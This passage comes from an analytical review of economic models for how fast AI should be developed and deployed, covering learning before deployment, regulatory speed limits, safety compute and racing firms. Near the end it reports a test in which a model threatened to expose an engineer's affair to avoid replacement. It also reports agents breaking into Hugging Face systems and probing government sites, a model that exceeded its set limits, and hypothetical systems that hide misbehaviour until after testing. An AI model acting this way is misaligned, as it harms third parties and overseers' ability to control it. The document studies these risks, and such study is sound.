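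That scenario removes the link between progress and safety on which the case for speed depends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar case, where the hazard is A·x, A is the level of technology, and safety policy makes x shrink as 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology. If technology stays frozen, the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent. If it grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance is 14 percent, and if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is the safest option here because protection improves with time anyway and technology only adds danger.

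For their main results, they instead assume that the planner always chooses the best safety policy. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy is far from optimal.

Suppose that society never gives up anything for safety, and that the hazard grows from its 2024 level in step with technology. Catastrophe is then eventually certain at any growth rate, but faster growth brings it sooner. The chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 640 years with no growth, 130 years with growth of 2 percent a year, and 100 years with growth of 3 percent.

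A more realistic failure is that governments adopt the right measures too late. Suppose they always choose the policy that would have been best T years earlier. With the simulation's exponents and state risk only, the risk over a given stretch of progress is then roughly proportional to

e^(1.2gT)/g,

where g is the growth rate. Faster growth still shortens the time spent at each level, but it also widens the gap between the technology in use and the technology that the rules were designed for. The risk is lowest when g = 1/(1.2T). If policy is 20 years late, that is about 4 percent a year, so ordinary growth of 2 percent is slower than the safest rate. If policy is 50 years late, the safest rate is about 1.7 percent.

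The same delay in safety policy does much more harm in a field that advances quickly. If these exponents applied to a technology whose capabilities grew by 50 percent a year, slowing it down would reduce risk whenever safety policy was more than about 20 months late. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a September 2026 essay, where he proposed slowing the improvement of AI models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

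## Delaying in order to learn how dangerous the technology is

In the earlier models, the planner knows the deployment risk and waits only while safety work lowers it. A planner may also wait because nobody knows how large the risk is. Such a delay lets the planner learn more about the risk, then deploy the technology if it looks safe and give it up if it does not, even though the technology becomes no safer in the meantime.

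### What waiting is worth in two periods

Suppose full use of a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 per period, for a net loss of 30 per period. Full use is therefore worth 2 per period on average. Ignoring discounting, a planner who could learn nothing more about the danger would adopt the technology at once, for an expected total of 4.

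Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, and that research during the first period will show whether the technology is dangerous. A planner who waits gives up the first period's expected value of 2, but in the second period adopts the technology only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting doubles the total expected value from 4 to 8, because it avoids a 20 percent chance of being stuck with a loss of 30.

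Waiting is better than adopting at once as long as the research has at least a one-in-three chance of revealing the danger when the technology is dangerous. Irreversibility matters more than the reliability of the research. If the planner could abandon the technology after bad news, adopting at once would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, and there would be no reason to wait.

### Adopting sector by sector

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. The planner initially believes that a disaster is coming with probability μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage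 proportional to the technology's productivity. With probability η, a sector that has switched cannot switch back.

Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and the damage is at least as large as the output it produces, the planner should switch a sector when

N − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·N/(ρ − g_N)].

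Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The discount rate is ρ, and d is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The brackets contain what a trapped sector loses, which is all future output from the old technology plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

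The numerical example uses a discount rate of 4 percent and an initial 20 percent chance of a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology then cannot switch back. The value of d ranges from 1 to 5. The two technologies start equally productive, but the old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent.

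After 20 quiet years, the new technology produces 12.7 percent more than the old one. For a sector with d = 1, the expected loss is 10.5 percent of old output, so the planner switches that sector to the new technology. For a sector with d = 2, the expected loss is 27.5 percent, so the planner waits until about year 29.

The next table applies the formula to all sectors, and also to a new technology that improves by 3.8 percent a year.

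| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer, and the planner starts with the least dangerous ones. Adoption speeds up because the expected loss is proportional to μ. Once μ is small, it halves about every 14 years, and each halving roughly doubles the excess damage the planner can tolerate. The planner therefore switches more sectors each decade than in the last, although by then it learns less from each quiet year than from the one before.

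The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so an extra unit of consumption is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. This argument for going slowly therefore does not depend on any assumption about gamma, and it holds even if the value of life relative to consumption never rises.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

The last two columns of the table show the result closest to the argument for delay. The planner starts using the faster-improving technology earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one. But from about year 22 the planner spreads it more slowly, and it reaches every sector about 15 years later.

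The reason is the term (d − 1)·N/(ρ − g_N). A trapped sector suffers damage that grows with the technology's capabilities. If capabilities grow 2.6 percent a year, the present value of all future damage is 71 times this year's damage, and at 3.8 percent it is 500 times. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but a planner who waits a year gives up only one year of them. As g_N approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

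Acemoglu and Lensman show that the result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption there, although gradual adoption is still best. When the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the delay.

Their numerical result also depends heavily on the discount rate. If it is 6 percent instead of 4, the same formula implies that the faster technology reaches every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31. In theory, faster growth still reduces adoption eventually, but at 6 percent this happens only after every sector has switched. So the striking version of the result requires a growth rate very close to the discount rate. Welfare also becomes infinite if growth exceeds the discount rate, so the model can't be applied to the growth of 10 or 30 percent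 a year that Jones and Houlden consider.

### If only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster becomes known at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that evidence of harm comes only from use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody uses the technology in the first period, the planner knows no more in the second.

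The two-period example from the start of this section shows how much this matters. The table gives the expected value over both periods for three levels of first-period use.

| How the planner learns | No use | Two thirds | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From research, adoption irreversible | 8.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| From use, adoption irreversible | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| From research, adoption reversible | 8.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
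| From use, adoption reversible | 2.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

If adoption is irreversible, the planner should wait when research can reveal the danger. If only use can reveal it, waiting is the worst of the three options, and the best plan is to adopt the technology in two thirds of the economy. A planner with no prospect of learning would adopt it fully, so irreversibility still justifies some caution.

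If adoption is reversible and only use reveals the danger, the planner should adopt fully even when the technology looks like a bad bet. Without learning, the planner would refuse it once the chance of danger exceeded 25 percent. With learning, trying it for one period is worthwhile up to a chance of 40 percent. With irreversible adoption, a pessimistic planner should still try it on a limited scale if the chance is between 25 and about 29 percent. (These figures come from solving the model directly, because some of the cutoffs in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.)

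The two papers disagree mainly about whether evidence about a technology's dangers comes with time or with use. Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory evidence works well when a technology behaves the same in the laboratory as in the world, as with drugs and building materials. He expects it to work less well for AI whose effects depend on how people respond. For example, testing an AI tutor on a few pupils would provide little evidence about how schools and exams would change once every pupil had one.

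His assumption about use is just as strong, because it implies that a trial covering 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of exposing the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows small trials to be more informative. It assumes that a trial covering a share x of the users needed for certainty produces information with probability x^a, where a is below 1. If a is 0.1, a trial on 1 percent of those users has a 63 percent chance of producing information.

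If certainty would require full adoption, and a successful trial gives conclusive information, the trial is worth about 5.8 in the irreversible example, compared with 4.7 for adopting the technology in two thirds of the economy under Gans's assumption. If a is 0.5, however, the trial succeeds only 10 percent of the time and is worth about 2.6. The case for a small trial followed by a decision therefore depends on how quickly the first few users reveal the danger. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them.

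### A speed limit when the firm knows more than the regulator

A regulator usually doesn't know how a firm learns about its own technology, or what the firm has already found. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works without this knowledge. Their model includes learning from the passage of time and learning from use, which can interact. For example, some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for several years.

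The firm in the model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to deploy the technology than society would be, perhaps because others bear part of the harm. It can't reverse what it has already deployed. In each period, the regulator limits deployment to the level it would choose itself based only on its own evidence. Below that limit, the firm pays no tax and decides how much to deploy. The regulator raises the limit as evidence of safety comes in, and stops raising it after bad news.

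Society's expected welfare is then at least as high as if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the firm knows. No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The firm's extra knowledge does no harm, as the earlier example with a loss of 30 shows. If the firm cares about only half of that loss, it continues until the chance of danger exceeds 40 percent, while society wants to stop once the chance exceeds 25 percent. If the firm privately discovers that the chance is 50 percent, it stops without being told to, which saves society an expected loss of 10 per period. Because the firm stops only when it learns that danger is very likely, the cases in which it continues are safer on average than the regulator assumed.

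A firm that thinks the chance is 30 percent continues even though society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this "weak optimism" and show how it can arise when harms are rare and extreme. As long as no disaster happens, the firm remains just confident enough to continue. Under a simple tax, the resulting loss to society can be arbitrarily large unless a hard limit caps it.

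If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is an advantage because a firm that expects the rules to change may adjust its behaviour to influence the new ones.

The guarantee protects society against the firm's hidden knowledge and motives, but not against the regulator's mistakes. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 2 percent when the evidence supports 20 percent will set the limit far too high. The limit also depends on how the regulator expects people to learn about the danger. In the two-period example, the first limit is zero if research will reveal the danger and two thirds if only use can reveal it, so Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman affects where the limit should be. Because the guarantee concerns expected welfare, a firm that obeys the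 limit can still cause a catastrophe.

### Learning about a catastrophe that leaves no survivors

If a technology might cause extinction, learning how dangerous it is can justify a long delay. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an AI is harmless and a 20 percent chance that deploying it carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. The average deployment risk is 10 percent, which is above Jones's cutoff of 7.1 percent for a planner with a gamma of 2, so without further evidence the planner gives up the AI.

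Now suppose a test would catch a dangerous AI nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. An AI that passes has only a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. This lowers the risk from deploying it to 1.2 percent, so the planner deploys it. A test available immediately raises expected welfare by about 5 percent compared with never deploying. If the test takes ten years to develop, the gain is still about 3 percent. The planner therefore waits and then deploys even though the AI never becomes safer, which could not happen when the planner knew the risk and it stayed constant.

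In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns that the technology is dangerous by living through a disaster, then withdraws it from the sectors that can still switch back. Society couldn't learn this way from extinction, because nobody would be left to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman note that they treat damage as lost output, which may be wrong for existential risk. Starting with a few low-risk sectors also gives little protection if a single deployed system could kill everyone.

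Surviving is some evidence of safety, but gathering that evidence is risky. In their numerical example, ten years without a disaster lower the estimated chance that one is coming from 20 to 13 percent. If the disaster were extinction and only using the technology could trigger it, society would have to accept an almost 8 percent risk of extinction to learn that much.

Society can learn whether a technology is dangerous at much less risk of extinction if the technology also causes smaller failures. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, meaning that it causes extinction at a rate of 5 percent a year and recognisable accidents ten times as often. Suppose also that society would stop using it after the first accident. Five years of use without an accident would lower the chance that it is dangerous to about 1.6 percent. The risk of extinction over those five years,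 judged at the start, would be about 1.7 percent.

Tests before release can sometimes provide such warnings without exposing the public. Anthropic described an example in the safety report it published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers gave the model an invented office job and let it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would do this in ordinary work. But the test revealed behaviour that developers could then study and try to prevent.

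A restricted release is closer to real use. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a limited release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before wider deployment. They write that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product for this reason.

Both methods work only if a dangerous system shows signs of danger while it is still weak or confined. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns of systems that misbehave only after a delay. The methods would miss these systems, which could pass every test and behave well in every limited release. In the last example, if half of all dangerous systems were of this kind, even a trial that detected all the others would lower the chance of danger only from 20 percent to 11 percent, however long it lasted. The deployment risk would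 then be 5.6 percent. The planner with a gamma of 2 would still deploy, but one with a gamma of 3, whose cutoff is 2.6 percent, would refuse. To reassure that planner, researchers would need a way to examine a system's goals directly instead of waiting for it to misbehave.

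## Carrying out a delay with limited compute, rivals and private firms

The planner in the timing models can wait for decades, but a government that holds back its own AI companies has much less time because companies abroad keep working. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the research group AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American methods and from training on the outputs of American models.

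The group describes four ways to use that year. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could also set minimum shares, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A third option limits companies to models at least nine months old when they do AI research. The fourth, which the group prefers if governments can do it well, is a cap on the existential risk from each company. Independent assessors would estimate that risk, which might have to stay below 1 percent a month. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight hour.

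### Whether a year is long enough

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government can promise both a cap on the risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task.

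A company divides its compute among customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research. At full speed these receive 45, 50 and 5 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The hazard rate at any moment is

(state risk + transition risk) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and knowledge gained early also protects against every later model.

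Gan caps the hazard at 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, which leaves a 6 percent chance of surviving a single month. This risk is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to meet it.

If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Safety research then gets 20 times its usual share of compute but moves only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns.

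The government allows 12 months of delay on top of the usual 18, so the company has 30 months. The 17.2-month minimum fits, although the company must also develop the stronger models in that time. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would exceed 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

### Learning first, then resuming the usual path

Gan then describes a way to keep both promises. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not build stronger models. Compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then follow the full-speed development path exactly a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research, and customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30.

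Resuming at the usual pace adds transition risk to the final model's state risk. This doubles the hazard, which must then be halved one more time. The policy therefore stays within the cap only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level.

At 69 percent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full speed at the same productivity carries a risk of about 88 percent, according to a calculation from the same equations. At full productivity, the policy lowers the risk from 75 to 2 percent. Gan compares the 8 percent with the 75 percent, but the two figures assume different levels of productivity.

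Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Versions of the delay that reduce this loss give customers more compute but require more productive safety research.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep the cap | Risk at full productivity | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
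| Full speed | – | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 5% of compute to safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% of compute to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

With a gamma of 2, the planner in *The AI Dilemma* accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent, so it would accept the 2 percent risk but refuse the 8 percent risk unless the AI also lengthened lives. A year's delay could therefore be enough, but only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes and customers give up a great deal.

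The cap alone guarantees little safety. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The first delay policy in the table does much better because its hazard is far below the cap for most of the takeoff.

### Judgments behind the numbers

The main inputs, which are the length of the takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the year that China needs, all come from the AI Futures Project, and none is a measurement. The project offers the first two only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them.

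Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from that example. The group guesses that a cap on risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent without losing the lead to China. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The conclusion that a year might be enough therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much a year would help.

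That guess is optimistic compared with the examples in earlier sections, where the deployment risk typically fell by 10 percent a year. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute lowers all later hazard by 64 percent. If research lowered the hazard by only 10 percent a year, halving it 5.8 times would take about 40 years.

A lower starting risk would not make the deadline easier to meet in this model, because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion, so the number of halvings stays the same. A government that kept the cap at 4.9 percent despite a lower starting risk would need less time.

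If safety research is less productive than assumed, the effect depends on whether the government has set a cap on danger or fixed shares of compute. Under a cap, the delay would grow to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter, by which time China would probably be ahead. Under fixed shares, the delay stays at a year, but the risk is higher than planned. If safety research achieves nothing, giving it 25 percent of compute and capability research 7.7 percent raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

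### Early or late safety work

The growth models put more effort into safety as people become richer. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that during a takeoff the company should put more of it at the start. A regulator limits the total services that customers lose and chooses when to move compute into safety. On the best path, as long as neither share is at a limit, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls at the monthly rate

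2δ/X + G − 2ρ + q.

Here δ is the current hazard, X is the cumulative risk still ahead, G is the growth rate of compute, ρ is the discount rate and q is the rate at which better models improve the services. The first term reflects that knowledge gained later has less danger left to reduce. The other terms reflect that early safety work takes less value from customers, because a given share of compute is worth less to them while compute is scarce and models are weak. Compute growth minus discounting alone lowers the ratio by more than 10 percent a month.

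Gan gives three reasons why the growth models differ. In those models, people value an extra unit of consumption less as they get richer, whereas Gan's regulator gives lost services the same weight at every date. The danger in Gan's model also ends with the takeoff, so late research protects almost nothing. Safety research in Gan's model depends on its share of compute, not the amount, so growth in total compute does not help it.

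Both results can be right because they apply to very different timescales. The wealth effect builds up over decades, so it could hardly outweigh the advantage of early safety knowledge during an 18-month takeoff.

Doing safety work early lowers the risk noticeably, even without a delay. If customers give up about two months' worth of services during the takeoff, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent, while concentrating the same sacrifice at the start lowers it to 51 percent. Without a delay, the risk would still be 30 percent even if customers gave up more than two thirds of their services during the takeoff, so moving compute to safety cannot replace the extra time in this scenario.

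The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous and can also do more of the safety research. In the risk-ceilings paper, Gan tests a 12-month pause with different start dates. A pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start would be month nine, but the risk would then be 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent for an immediate pause. Waiting much longer would be dangerous, since three quarters of the full-speed risk comes in the last three months.

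### Why competing companies go faster

All of this assumes that companies follow the rule. Without a rule, a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The company would also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much these incentives could speed up development by three companies. Arriving a month earlier benefits a company in two ways. It receives its profits sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of their value, and it is more likely to win the commercial lead, which Gan's parameters make worth another 2.5 percent. But a company that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own research, a third of the total. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would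 lower the cumulative risk by more than

3 × (0.0025 + 0.025) = 0.083.

If a common rule delays all three companies equally, none of them loses ground, and every company's delay lowers the risk for all. Another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative risk by more than 0.0025. Under the common rule, the companies take 69 months to complete the takeoff and the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent, compared with 18 months and 75 percent in the race.

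Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The 2.5 percent is therefore the advantage that would explain that speed, and nobody has measured it. The common rule maximizes the companies' own profits but ignores what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

Even so, the rule would delay the end of the takeoff by more than four years. If China needs only one year to catch up, American companies could not follow it safely on their own. An agreement between the companies could end their race with each other, but a delay this long would also require an agreement with China.

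Adding more firms makes each one race harder, because each is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. Gan reports a similar result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed rather than safety when the same total is split among more of them.

In Gan's model, open publication would slow all companies to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead if every company published its discoveries immediately. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

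### When rivals can restrain each other

Companies in Gan's race choose one share of compute for research and keep it throughout the takeoff, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

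A firm developing at top speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and both prefer to race when the hazard is smaller than this. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than that. If the hazard is between these two values, each firm does what it expects the other to do.

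Suppose top-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 8 percent, and safety advances at half the top speed. Suppose also that the hazard is constant while the leading firm is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 1 percent a year, the firms race. Between 1 and 5 percent, they may race or hold back, and above 5 percent a permanent race is no longer stable. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because the firms then give up less growth by holding back.

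These cutoffs reflect only lost profits, so the firms may race when the rest of society would want them to stop. Restraint also becomes harder once safety is far behind, because the leader would face the danger throughout a long wait for safety to catch up and may do better by racing on. This is a reason to agree on a delay early.

Secrecy makes such an agreement less stable, because a firm that can develop new models privately before deploying them can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a hazard of 1.1 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, solving Fudenberg and Koh's equations shows that the agreement holds only if firms can hide their progress for less than about 15 months. With a hazard of 1.5 percent, it holds even if they can hide their progress for almost six years. Inspections of unreleased models therefore matter most when the danger is only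 just large enough for the firms to cooperate.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind developed less safely. If companies behave the same way, a delay that lets one pull ahead could lead the others to develop less safely. But the result is exploratory and needs confirmation, and players in the experiment who took risks endangered only themselves.

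### Taxes, insurance and limits

When a firm harms others, economists usually propose a tax equal to the expected harm. According to Gan, a 2023 paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles shows that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk.

For example, suppose a regulator estimates a 2 percent chance that releasing a model causes a disaster, which would cost the developer 400 and everyone else 600. The expected loss is 20, so a release that earns 15 should not go ahead. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would be 12. With that tax, a developer who agrees with the regulator expects 15 − 8 − 12 = −5 and holds the model back, but one who thinks the risk is zero expects 15 − 12 = 3 and releases it.

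A tax above 15 would stop the second developer. But it would also stop a developer who agrees with the regulator and has a model that would earn 21, even though that release is worth more than the expected loss. One tax cannot correct both developers' decisions, and the most optimistic developers are the most likely to release a dangerous model. A limit on deployment avoids this problem because it binds developers whatever they believe, though the regulator still has to judge the risk correctly.

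*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends mandatory insurance for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Insurers would then have a reason to demand basic precautions. This could work for large accidents that leave victims to compensate, and precautions against those might also lower the risk of extinction. But an insurer would pay no claims after human extinction, so the premium would not reflect that risk.

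### Danger before public release

Most of the models assume that the danger begins at deployment. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written in a personal capacity on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that much of the danger may come earlier, when a company uses a new AI model for its own research. If that model has harmful goals, it could pass them on to the more capable system it helps to build. People may no longer be able to stop this successor by the time the company considers releasing it.

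Delaying only the public release would not prevent harm from the company's internal use of the model. Suppose a model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, half of it from use inside the company. Even if safety work during the delay removes all the danger from public release, a 5 percent risk remains, and the public has gone without the benefits. Outside researchers and governments also have less chance to learn what the newest systems can do, while the company's lead grows.

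The author gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks an earlier release would have been better, because the model does not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The argument is weaker if the main danger is misuse. Keeping a model from the public denies it to people who want to make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and gives defenders time to prepare. Public release can also speed up AI research elsewhere, which the author considers perhaps its biggest drawback. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. The relevant date for the timing rules in earlier sections may therefore be the day a company starts using a model to build the next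 one.

### What companies have done

Anthropic had promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that expects its rivals to race has an obvious reason to make this change. But if several companies with this policy are close together, none of them has to pause.

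Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rival companies supported Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, when he called for a slowdown in September. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could protect established companies from competition. In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI says that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

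On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so each company gains as much from racing as before. Audits might still lower the risk by improving safety work, but in Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent if the race continues.

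OpenAI has paused some work on its own. During a test in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of ordinary safety research would lower later hazard by about 4 percent.

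OpenAI has also restricted what it releases. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set in tests.

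A second pause in September was closer to the kind of delay the argument supports. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The length of this pause depends on safety progress, like that of the planner who waits until the risk is low enough. But OpenAI has competitors, which the planner does not, and in Gan's model competitors slow down only partially when one company holds back.
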